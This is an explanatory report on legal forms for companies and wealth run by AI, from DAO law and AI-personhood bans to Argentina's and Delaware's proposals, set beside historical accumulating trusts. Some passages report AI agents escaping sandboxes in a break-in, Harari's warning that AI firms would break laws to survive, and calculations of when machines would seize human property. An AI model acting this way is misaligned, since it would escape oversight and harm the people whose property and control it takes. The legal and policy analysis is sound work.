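Some American states have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members typically vote with digital tokens and carry out decisions through programs on a blockchain. Wyoming's 2021 statute let a DAO register as an LLC and call itself "algorithmically managed", but only if its programs could be updated. A DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year would dissolve. The statute gives a legal form to a group of people who use software, but does not expressly allow the software to operate without them.

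Courts have been unsympathetic to DAOs that never registered. In 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a trading platform, after finding that a regulator could sue it as an association. In 2024 another judge in the same district let a claim proceed against large investors in Lido DAO, on the theory that they were partners in an ordinary business and so could be personally liable for everything it owed. Both cases involved software with people behind it, but they suggest that judges will look hard for such people before concluding that there are none.

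A trust is a more familiar way to separate title from benefit. The trustee holds title and has to use the property for somebody else. English law normally requires a beneficiary who could sue the trustee, with exceptions for charities and a few other purposes, such as looking after a pet. Many American states allow pet trusts too. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, and in 2008 a New York judge cut the amount to $2 million. So a court may allow property to be held for the benefit of a being that can't own it, and may also reduce the amount if it finds it excessive.

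The Cayman Islands and several US states allow trusts that have a purpose but no beneficiary. The purpose could conceivably be to keep a program running and reinvest its profits. A trustee with legal personality would still hold title, though, and the founder usually also has to appoint someone to enforce the purpose. In some places, time limits on trusts would end the arrangement.

Foundations come closest to wealth without an owner. They can own companies but have no shareholders, and many cryptocurrency projects already use them. A Cayman foundation company may have no members, provided that it has a supervisor. Courts are used to foundations and to purpose trusts in places that allow them, but letting software make every decision is untested. Fagan cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher for the view that a board that delegates decisions to AI has to keep some power to overrule it.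 English company directors also have a statutory duty to exercise independent judgment.

A board could keep the power to reject a program's proposals but never use it. No court appears to have decided how long directors can approve everything a program proposes before they breach their duty. A foundation with no shareholders also has fewer people who might bring such a case.

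## Bills for and against companies run by AI

Many loopholes in company law exist because the people who wrote it assumed that a company would have people in it. Legislators no longer assume this. Four US states have passed laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person, and officials in Argentina and Delaware have proposed new kinds of company for software to run. Neither proposal had become law by autumn 2026.

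### What the bans rule out

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), AI was almost an afterthought in the bill, which also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Most of the public argument was about those. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* describes a similar case in Washington State. After voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights, a state representative proposed outlawing legal status for nonhuman things in general, including AI, weather and astronomical objects.

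Newer bills are about AI itself, and some of them list particular things it may not do.

| State | Status | What it denies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Legal personhood |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Legal personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Legal personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Inclusion in the word "person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 | Legal personhood |
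| Ohio (HB 469) | Bill, not law by September 2026 | Property, corporate office, marriage, consciousness |
| Missouri | Bill, not law by September 2026 | Much the same list as Ohio |
| Wisconsin (AB 959) | Did not pass | Much the same list as Ohio |

The bill tracker FastDemocracy shows that Tennessee's bill became law as Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other. AI Frontiers also counts the bill as law, but The Regulatory Review lists it as pending.

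Tennessee's law is narrower than the bill its sponsors filed, which would also have defined "life" and "natural person". According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate cut the text to say only that "person" in the state's code doesn't include AI, algorithms, programs, computer hardware or any other machine. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gave robot chief executives as one reason for acting, but the law doesn't clearly stop a company from having one. The original bill, Tennessee General Assembly's *An Act to amend Tennessee Code Annotated, Title 1*, still includes corporations and companies in the definition of "person", and the Senate's amendment doesn't remove them. A company run by software therefore remains a person and can own assets that the software itself can't.

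The enacted laws deny AI personhood, which also prevents it from holding title, so they don't need to mention property. AI Frontiers expects them to have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from recognising AI as a person. The ban on AI holding corporate office in the Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills would matter more, because a program can control a great deal of property through a company without owning any of it. But a company could comply by appointing a human officer who signs whatever the program proposes. American courts also generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed when deciding who may run it, so an Ohio ban might not affect a Delaware company that does business in Ohio.

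Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, justifies his bill by the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI, a reason that doesn't depend on what AI is like inside. The Regulatory Review objects that all of these laws close the question permanently, because none has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science. That is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own statute, and repealing a ban, unlike withdrawing a grant of property, takes nothing away from anyone. Courts could also intervene sooner. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law on the ground that it takes over a job that belongs to judges.

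### Argentina's optional humans

On 3 June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced a type of company called the "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times*. According to Daily Maverick's description of the article, AI agents or robots would own and operate the company, and it could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. Milei presented it as the successor to the limited liability company, which he traced to the Dutch East India Company.

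The bill that the government had sent to Congress five days earlier is more limited. It would replace the company law of 1972, and its article 14 would create the "automated company". According to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, such a company does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. It must include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and it is liable with its own assets for any damage its systems cause.

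Sturzenegger told a Senate committee that the proposed AI-run company is a subtype of the ordinary share company and keeps all the usual obligations, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the national company registry, said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media had made more of the idea than the bill did, and that AI still can't hold rights in Argentina.

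If Vítolo is right, AI agents couldn't own the company's shares. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* confirms that the rights, duties and assets would belong to the company. So an automated company without human shareholders would need another legal person as its shareholder, perhaps a second company, which would need a shareholder too. The final owner might be a person, a foundation or a government, or two companies might own each other. Company laws commonly restrict such mutual ownership, but it would be the nearest legal equivalent to what Milei described.

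The bill also recognises DAOs, but only those that agree to identify all their members and beneficial owners. The head of the registry told senators that his office had tried to follow the international standards on money laundering. Under those standards, a person can be a beneficial owner through control alone, so the register could be complete and still not show who gets the money.

The Senate resisted. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party there, announced that automated companies would need someone to answer for them. How much this changes depends on whether that someone must be human. El Cronista reported that the new text would require identifiable humans, but La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* quoted Bullrich as wanting at least one legal person on the governing body with the competence to control automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. In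 September more than 30 Argentine organisations asked her to remove article 14 and the DAO chapter altogether, complaining in C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* that the promised changes still hadn't appeared.

In October the bill was still before the Senate. That month, Sturzenegger told an AI conference that the companies would operate autonomously under human supervision, and that Congress had reached a consensus on this, according to La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026). A human supervisor would make it clearer whom to blame when something goes wrong, but wouldn't give any human a right to the profits.

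### Delaware's single member

Delaware's proposal is more detailed and more cautious. Its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, announced the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) in a July commentary for Fortune (2026). More than two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered in Delaware, so other states may well copy what it does. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that the proposal was still a draft that no legislator had introduced. Lawmakers expect to consider it when they return in January.

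Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, an AIC holds its own property, and an AI agent manages the company. Its one member is entitled to the profits. The agent can decide to pay out money, and so can the member, as long as the company keeps enough capital. The member can also change the agent's training or dissolve the company, and receives whatever remains after the debts. The July commentary says the company sues at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name.

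The draft also rules out the company with no members that the previous section described. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change that rule. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, so a chain made only of AICs is impossible.

Companies could form AICs only within a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator exempts chosen firms from some of the usual rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last at most 24. The draft allows an individual to be a member, but it admits only business entities to the sandbox, so every member would be a firm. A committee with ten voting members would choose the firms. It would include the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, and nobody could appeal its decisions in court. Each applicant would have to swear that it can shut its agent down.

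Whether such a company's wealth would reach people depends partly on who its customers can be. An AIC in the sandbox may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual. This rule is presumably meant to protect consumers, but read literally, it would let AICs trade with other businesses, including other AICs, and not with a person buying something for their own use. People would then benefit only indirectly, through the companies that AICs supply.

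The second detail is that Delaware would treat an AIC as a partnership for state taxes. Partners normally owe tax on their share of the profits even if the partnership keeps the money, so a member would owe tax without receiving any cash if the software paid nothing out. That would give the member a strong reason to order a payout, which the draft allows.

| Proposal | Who holds title | Who has control | Who gets the income |
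|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, as Milei announced it | The company | Software | Shareholders, if there are any |
| Argentina, with the promised change | The company | Software, with a responsible person or company supervising | Shareholders |
| Delaware's draft | The company | Software day to day, with the member able to overrule it | The member |

On paper, Delaware's AIC is an ordinary subsidiary, except that an AI manages it. How it operates in practice depends on whether the member uses its powers, and companies have long had the same problem with shareholders who never vote.

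Critics have focused on who would supervise the trial. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that one of the plan's two authors would help run the sandbox and that the other's company is building the system. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that Delaware's Department of State declined to say whether it was paying Norm Ai. Many records from the trial would also be exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether it worked.

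Stephanie Hansen, a state senator, told WHYY that recent incidents had made her hesitant, including a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI sandbox subcommittee, replied that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, and that a legal sandbox is different. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is right, but it doesn't resolve Hansen's concern, because the legal sandbox relies on each firm's promise that it can switch off its agent, and an agent that has escaped its computing environment may be hard to switch off.

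### Fining a company with nobody in it

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times*. He argued that prison, the strongest deterrent for a human executive, would not deter a machine. AI-run companies could become experts in finding legal loopholes, he wrote, and would be hard to deter from breaking the law if doing so helped them survive. He warned that a country could end up with non-human corporations governing its people. Milei had invoked Amsterdam in the time of the Dutch East India Company, and Harari responded with the example of Batavia, the port on Java that the same company ruled for its own profit.

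Milei answered through the presidency that legal personality would make these entities easier to govern. An agent outside the legal system is hard to punish, but authorities can monitor a registered company, fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. Vítolo makes a similar argument but would go further and give legal personality to AI itself in order to regulate it.

Nobody can imprison an ordinary company either, which weakens Harari's point about prison. But as AI Frontiers notes, penalties on an ordinary company work through the people in it, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. If a company run by AI has human shareholders, a fine costs them money, and they can respond by replacing the software. Without human shareholders, a fine can only work by changing what the software does, which it might if the software pursues goals that need money or computing power. Researchers at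 the University of Buenos Aires warn that nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system will stick to given objectives in every situation, which makes it hard to predict how one would respond to a fine. Milei made human shareholders optional, but his reply works best for companies that have them.

If a court dissolves a company run by a program, the program could be running a new one the next morning. Human directors of a dissolved company may face personal consequences, and courts can ban them from running another. A registry could keep a list of banned programs, but it would struggle to recognise one that somebody had slightly edited. Seizing assets is more reliable, because a new company needs money, but it works only if a court can reach the assets.

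Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, objects more broadly that our institutions assume nobody can mass-produce persons, whereas programs can be copied. Copying is plainly a problem for voting, but neither Argentina nor Delaware proposes to let machines vote. It is less of a problem for property, since a thousand copies of a program with $50,000 between them are no richer than one program with $50,000. It does cause trouble when each copy gets its own limit on what it can lose.

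### Would owners be peaceful?

Some scholars think machines should be allowed to own property to keep people safe. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein describe people and capable AI systems as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. If people may delete or retrain a machine at will, and the machine owns nothing, it gains little by cooperating. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Each side could then gain from a long series of small trades, and would lose all future trades if it started a fight.

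The essayist Guive Assadi argues that machines that own property depend on the same legal rules that protect human property, so machines that took what people own would weaken the protection of their own assets.

Owning property would deter a machine from seizing more only if it had enough to lose. Suppose a machine could try to seize human property worth 100, but would lose everything it owned if it failed. With an even chance of success, a machine that owns nothing gains 50 on average by trying. A machine that already owns 150 would end up with either 250 or nothing, an average of 125, so it does better by leaving people alone. At these odds, that is true of any machine that owns more than 100. The threshold rises to 900 if the chance of success is 90 per cent, and to 9,900 if it is 99 per cent. Property is therefore a stronger deterrent while machines might still lose, and a much weaker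 one once they are almost sure to win.

Trade improves these odds as long as people produce something machines would buy, because a machine that ruins its trading partners loses what they would have supplied. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect this benefit of trading with people to shrink. The argument also applies only to machines with something to lose, and if machines multiply as they do in Korinek's model, most would own almost nothing. Producing the cautious property owners that Salib and Goldstein have in mind might require a limit on copying as well as a right to own things.

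Governments have often taken property from one group while protecting everyone else's, which weakens Assadi's argument. The United States took land from Native Americans for generations while upholding the titles of the settlers who moved onto it. Machines could make a similar rule against humans, and could easily tell the two groups apart. The argument is stronger if people and machines own the same companies, because it is harder to expropriate half of a company's shareholders without alarming the other half.

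AI Frontiers takes no firm side on personhood. It accepts that a powerful AI could use property rights to accumulate wealth at everybody else's expense, but adds that such a system might not need them. Even if property rights kept the machines peaceful, machines that save more than people do would still accumulate wealth faster. People would then be giving up part of their future share of wealth in exchange for safety, which could be a good trade because their consumption would still be growing.

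None of the current bills would test whether owning property makes machines peaceful, because a test would require letting a machine keep property. Under Delaware's bill, the agent would own nothing, and its company's profits would go to the member.

### Many small companies and one shared fault

Investors have a more ordinary reason to want AI companies, which is to limit their liability. The investor Dave Blundin claims that the world's largest asset manager has an AI adviser that is 99.9 per cent accurate but can't use it in the United States for fear of lawsuits over the other 0.1 per cent. At that rate, if a million customers each took one piece of advice, a thousand would get bad advice. A liability shield limits an owner's loss to what the owner put into the company and leaves customers to bear the rest.

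Patibanda-Sanchez says Delaware aims to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, still worries about "outsourcing liability." Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why the usual protections may fail. According to the abstract reprinted in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, AI entities differ from ordinary firms in how cheaply owners can create them and in how many of them run on the same model.

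When companies are cheap to create, an owner can limit what victims collect by splitting a business up. Suppose a company with $10 million runs 100 AI agents, and one of them causes $5 million of harm. The victims can collect the full amount. If the owner had divided the $10 million equally among 100 companies, each running one agent, the victims could collect only $100,000, or 2 per cent of their loss. A rule that every company must hold at least $100,000 would not help them, because each company would already hold that much. The Delaware draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 per AIC, so the split would cost only $100,000 a year in tax.

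The shared model causes a different problem. If the 100 agents fail independently and about one fails each year, the companies can insure each other, and each pays a hundredth of the damage. But if all of them run on the same model, a single defect can make them all fail on the same day. If each causes $5 million of harm, the total is $500 million, and the companies have $10 million between them. A pool of such companies can't cover that, because every member would owe damages at once.

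The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect, but Zucca finds that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank sells off bundles of loans. Regulators make the bank keep at least 5 per cent of the risk so that it has a reason to lend carefully. An AI developer would take enough care only if it bore nearly all the losses that the companies using its model can't pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it would have to bear the full harm.

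Capital requirements may not help with the rarest disasters. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in any given year. Suppose a shared failure has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year, and the developer could cut that to 0.1 per cent. Both figures are below 0.5 per cent, so, assuming no other losses, the required capital is the same either way and the developer gets no credit for reducing the risk. Zucca recommends adding up liability across all the companies that one owner controls, making developers liable for defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital for that liability, and judging capital rules partly by the incentives they create.

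Delaware's draft goes some way towards the first of these, perhaps further than its drafters intended. The member must keep adding money so that the company's assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and a creditor can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million loses a lawsuit for $5 million. On a literal reading, the member would have to add $4 million plus the minimum, which is about what it would owe without limited liability. But the draft also says that a member isn't personally liable for the company's debts merely for being the member, so a court would have to decide which provision takes priority. Even if the creditor won, the member might be another thinly funded company, although applicants to the sandbox must prove that they have adequate capital. The draft places no special liability on the model's developer unless the developer is the member.

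If a government capped how much an AI-run company could own, a program could stay below the cap by spreading its assets over enough companies, just as a business can be split up to limit its liability for accidents. The government would need to apply the remedy Zucca suggests for liability and count everything under common control together.

### What the public thinks

In a June 2026 poll of registered US voters by Noble Predictive Insights for the news service The Center Square, 77 per cent said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 per cent said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel, who cites the poll, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, but the margin is too wide to depend much on who reports it.

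Question wording still makes a large difference to poll results. The Sentience Institute, a research group that favours legal protection for all sentient beings, surveyed a total of about 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Respondents had to suppose that the AI could feel, and the question didn't specify which rights. The 2026 poll offered human control as the alternative, which many people would choose regardless of their views on machines that suffer. Because the questions differed so much, the two figures can't show whether support has fallen.

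In a 2020 study, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 people online about eleven rights that future AI systems and robots might have. Respondents opposed most of them but favoured protection against cruelty. They became more sympathetic after reading about nonhuman entities that already have legal rights, so early opinions may not be very firm. A smaller, more representative sample of 164 Americans gave similar answers.

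A later study by Lima and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, is the most relevant to the dispute between Milei and Harari. Participants wanted to punish automated systems that caused harm, even though they didn't think punishment would deter anything. They were also unwilling to let the systems hold any assets, so the systems would have no money to pay a fine.

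## Historical cases of wealth left to accumulate

A few rich people left instructions to keep reinvesting their money after they died. Their funds had human trustees and, eventually, human heirs, but for decades or centuries most of the income was not meant to benefit anyone alive. Legislators were alarmed enough to pass laws against the practice.

### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and financier, died in 1797 and left his widow and children comparatively little. As Sitkoff (2005) recounts in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, his trustees had to invest the bulk of the estate, about £600,000, and reinvest all the income until the last of nine male descendants died. The fortune would then pass to the senior male line, and the nine themselves would receive nothing from it.

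The family sued. Its lawyers called the scheme "posthumous avarice", and the Lord Chancellor thought it unkind, but he upheld it in 1799 and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. English law already let people delay when someone would own their property outright, but only for the lifetimes of people already alive and a short time afterwards. The Lords held that trustees could reinvest the income for the same period.

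A well-known estimate that Thellusson's fund would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million had frightened the public. Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800 without waiting for the Lords to rule on his will. The Act let future donors order reinvestment only for their own lifetime, for 21 years after their death, or during the childhood of certain heirs. It came too late to apply to Thellusson's own will. In 1849 a Pennsylvania judge also warned that such a trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state".

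Even the highest estimate, £38.4 million, didn't justify that. The statistician Patrick Colquhoun put all the property in Britain and Ireland in 1812 at about £2.7 billion, so £38.4 million would have been about 1.4 per cent of it.

When the last of the nine, a grandson named Charles, died in 1856, the fund held less than £1 million. Part of the gap may be due to timing. At 5 per cent a year, £600,000 takes about 71 years to reach £19 million and about 85 to reach £38.4 million, but the trust lasted only 59. In that time it should have reached £10.7 million at 5 per cent, but it grew by less than 0.9 per cent a year.

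Sitkoff blames legal rules that steered trustees towards mortgages and bonds, as well as fees and commissions, which were especially heavy because a court supervised the trust. In *Maybe my father’s Dickens tale wasn’t fiction after all*, James Thellusson (2025), a descendant, considers whether the case inspired the long-running lawsuit in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*. Legal costs consume the whole estate in the novel, but they did not consume all of the Thellusson fortune.

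### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent to young tradesmen who had finished their apprenticeships, and to add the interest to the fund. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, he forecast that each fund would hold £131,000 after 100 years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works, and the remaining £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 by 1990, when the city and its state would divide it. His arithmetic is right. At the exchange rate of his time, the final sum he forecast was worth about $18 million for each city.

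In 1990 Franklin's gift to Boston was worth about $4.5 million and his gift to Philadelphia about $2 million, according to Mental Floss' *200 Year Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* gives slightly higher figures. Woltman (1990) reported only $520,000 for Philadelphia in *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, but that is probably the city's share alone, since Franklin left about 26 per cent to the cities and the rest to the states. Boston's fund reached about a quarter of what Franklin expected, and Philadelphia's about an eighth.

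Most of Philadelphia's shortfall dates from the first century. By 1907 its fund held only $172,350, having grown by about 3.2 per cent a year. The city gave $133,076 of this to the Franklin Institute, a science museum, and kept about $39,000. If nobody took out any more, the remainder then grew by about 5 per cent a year until 1990, as Franklin had assumed, but from a far smaller base than he planned. Prices rose about fourteenfold over those 83 years, so what the money could buy rose only about fourfold.

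According to Time's *Ben's Bad Calculation*, defaulting borrowers drained Franklin's funds in the mid-nineteenth century. Apprenticeship was also dying out, which left fewer of the borrowers Franklin had in mind. The Christian Science Monitor also cites incompetence, missing records and graft. A Boston banker quoted in Carosa's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017) credited his city's better results to keeping politicians out. Restrictions on investment also mattered. A second article by Carosa (2017) compares Boston's fund with the Schoellkopf Fund, a private fund with few such restrictions. During the 1950s, Boston's fund grew by 75 per cent and the Schoellkopf Fund by 285 per cent.

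People still benefited from Franklin's funds throughout. The funds lent money to tradesmen and later to more than 7,000 medical students in Boston, and helped pay for a technical college there and the museum in Philadelphia. Franklin had ordered his trustees to grow the funds by lending to people who needed money, so even the accumulation helped people.

### Holdeen's plan to abolish taxes

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer who admired Franklin's plan, wanted governments to live off invested money instead of taxes. He correctly calculated that one cent, invested at 4 per cent for 1,000 years, would grow to a thousand trillion dollars. The United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975) describes about 186 agreements he made with his daughters or friends to create trusts, many of which were to last for 500 or 1,000 years and then pay everything to the state of Pennsylvania.

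He planned to pay out some of the income. A 500-year trust from 1945 was to give a Unitarian church association one five-hundredth of the income after the first year, two five-hundredths after the second and so on, until the association received all of it at the end. The tax authorities spent decades trying to tax the trusts and mostly lost.

The Unitarians did more damage by suing to receive all the income immediately. Their lawyers argued that the trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money, according to a 1996 *Philadelphia Inquirer* report quoted in Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund and the “Unimaginable Power” of the Holdeen Trusts*. In 1977 a Philadelphia judge ruled in their favour. In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania confirmed that the orders to accumulate had been void from the start. By then nobody in the case was defending the full 500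 or 1,000 years of accumulation. Pennsylvania wanted only to keep what had built up so far, more than $12 million by one estimate, but lost.

The judges relied on a test that the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1964) had applied to a 400-year trust for a Masonic home. Under that test, a charity may accumulate income only for as long as is reasonable given its purpose. The Pennsylvania court saw no reason to neglect people in need for four centuries in order to turn about $50,000 into nearly $15 million.

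Were the Unitarians' lawyers right about the world's money? Suppose a fund starts with a millionth of a country's wealth, which is roughly what $12 million was in the United States in 1979. Everyone earns 5 per cent, but other people spend part of their income, so their wealth grows by only 3 per cent a year. If the fund reinvests everything, it catches up with everybody else combined after

ln 1,000,000 / 0.02 ≈ 690 years.

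An accumulating trust earning the same return as other investors can amass disproportionate wealth by spending less than they do, as in the saving race described earlier. This contradicts Sitkoff, who writes that such a trust would have to outperform all other investments.

However, Holdeen's own formula would have prevented this. After 400 years, a 1,000-year trust would pay out 40 per cent of its income each year, or 2 per cent of its assets, and so grow by 3 per cent, the same rate as everyone else's wealth. Its share of the country's wealth would peak at about 55 millionths and then decline. The danger would be real only if other people's wealth grew much more slowly than the fund's return.

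### Why compounding fell short

| Fund | Starting sum | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thellusson | £600,000 in 1797 | £19 million to £38.4 million | Under £1 million in 1856 |
| Franklin, Boston | £1,000 in 1790 | £4,061,000 in 1990, about $18 million | About $4.5 million |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | £1,000 in 1790 | The same | $2 million to $2.3 million |
| Holdeen | $2.8 million, paid in over the years | Quadrillions of dollars or more after some centuries | Over $20 million, after courts had stopped the accumulation |

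Costs and cautious investments limited the growth of Thellusson's fund, and bad loans and bad management limited Franklin's. Holdeen's was growing well until judges intervened, so it is mainly evidence about courts, not compounding. Even small annual losses make a long forecast far too high if it ignores them. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year for 200 years grows to about 17,000 times its original size, but if fees and defaults take 2 percentage points a year, it grows to only about 370 times.

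These funds are also a poor sample because they are famous for disappointing people or ending up in court. ProPublica's *The Great Inheritors* traces how three American families used trusts and good lawyers to preserve their fortunes for a century, despite taxes that Congress had designed to reduce them. Those families had people who watched over the money and expected to benefit from it.

### The Church's land

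The oldest of the legal limits dealt with an owner that never died. In medieval England, a lord collected a payment when a tenant's heir took over the land, and ran the estate himself if the heir was a child. An abbey had no heirs, so when a tenant gave land to an abbey, the lord lost this income for good. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I banned gifts of land to religious bodies and let lords seize any land transferred in breach of the ban.

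Donors then gave land to friends, who held title and passed the income to the monks. Parliament closed that loophole in 1391, but the Crown sold exemptions, and the Church still held perhaps a quarter of English land when Henry VIII seized the monasteries in the 1530s. England repealed the last of its mortmain laws in 1960.

An asset can benefit someone who isn't allowed to own it. When mortmain laws restricted monks' ownership of land, their friends held it for them, much as a company can hold title for a program.

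### Twenty-one years after a life

The rule against perpetuities dates from 1682. Roughly, it requires any future claim to property to be certain, from the start, to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner makes the gift. A father can therefore leave land to his son for life and then to whichever grandchildren reach 21, but he can't choose among descendants two centuries away. According to Sitkoff, the rule exists to keep property saleable and to stop people from controlling the future beyond what they can reasonably foresee.

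The lives used to measure how long a trust can last must be human. In 1932 an Irish judge ruling on a will that provided for the owner's dogs refused to measure the period by a dog's life. The same rule would also prevent a program that runs forever from extending the period.

Thellusson provoked the rule against accumulations. Topham explains in *The Rule Against Accumulation* that it limits how long trustees can keep adding income to a fund while nobody receives or enjoys it. American courts have commonly allowed accumulation for as long as the separate rule against perpetuities lets a trust keep its final owner uncertain.

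Both rules are now much weaker. A 1986 change to federal tax law let Americans put a limited sum, originally $1 million, into a trust and keep it free of inheritance taxes for as long as the trust lasted. States competed for trust business by letting trusts last forever. By 2005 twenty had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts, and Sitkoff and a colleague estimate that about $100 billion had moved to such states by 2003. Texas has allowed trusts of up to 300 years since 2021. Delaware and South Dakota also repealed their limits on accumulation. England repealed its limit for most new private trusts in 2009, though these can last only 125 years, and it still limits accumulation by charities, generally to 21 years.

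Sitkoff thinks the failure of Thellusson's fund shows that the fear of accumulation was misplaced. But expensive management was much of what held the fund back, and a modern fund can avoid that.

Neither rule would do much to limit a company run by software. Both apply to property that passes from one person to another over time, or to income that a trustee holds for somebody, but a company owns its assets outright from the first day and can keep them indefinitely.

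### Taxing profits that companies keep

Shareholders owe income tax on dividends, so the owners of an American company can delay tax by leaving profits in the company. The accumulated earnings tax is meant to discourage this. It takes 20 per cent of profits that a company keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business to save its shareholders tax. Most companies can accumulate a total of $250,000 without justifying it.

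The tax applies to idle money, so it does not address the worry that machines would keep all their money in use. An AI-run company that spent all its income on data centres would probably owe nothing, because expansion is a business need. If it had no shareholders, it would also be hard to say whose tax it was avoiding.

The law professors Brooks and Gamage show that under early American income taxes, a shareholder's portion of a company's undistributed earnings counted as the shareholder's own income. Delaware's draft for AI companies would tax the member in a similar way.

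### Five per cent a year

American law has a more direct remedy for private foundations, charities that usually depend on one family's or company's money. Since 1969 they have had to distribute a minimum amount each year, now about 5 per cent of the value of their investments. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30 per cent of the shortfall, and 100 per cent if it still doesn't distribute the money. Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination of Charitable Trust* describes a foundation that complained about this duty when it asked a court, unsuccessfully, to end a trust.

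A fund that earns 7 per cent a year and pays out 5 per cent of its opening value at the end of each year grows by 2 per cent a year.

| After | Value with no payout | Value with a 5% payout | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2,946 | 269 | 423 |
| 100 years | 86,772 | 724 | 1,561 |

The fund doubles about every ten years without the payout and every 35 years with it. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the fund that pays out only keeps up with them. If they rise by 3 per cent, after a century it can buy less than two fifths of what it could at the start. At a 10 per cent return, the same payout would also stop machine wealth from outgrowing human wealth, because machine wealth would grow by 5 per cent a year and human wealth by 6.

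The 1969 law also introduced a far milder tax of 4 per cent on foundations' investment income. In the North Carolina Supreme Court's *Davison v. Duke University* (1973), the Duke Endowment faced this tax, about $4,640 a year, on roughly $116,000 of yearly income from money that its trustees had withheld and accumulated.

A payout requirement makes a foundation give money away, but it doesn't ensure that the money reaches anyone in need. Foundations can meet the requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity that can hold the money for years.

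### If the trustee were software

The deaths of trustees didn't hold these funds back, since other people took over, and Franklin's funds lasted the full 200 years. Software would have a bigger advantage in cost and discipline than in longevity, because it takes no commission and wouldn't favour political friends. Even at 4 per cent, with no fees or lawsuits, Thellusson's £600,000 would have grown to about £6 million. But a program has to pay for servers and repairs, and fixed instructions go out of date in software just as they did in Franklin's will. A program that could revise its own strategy would avoid that problem, though its owners might find it harder to predict.

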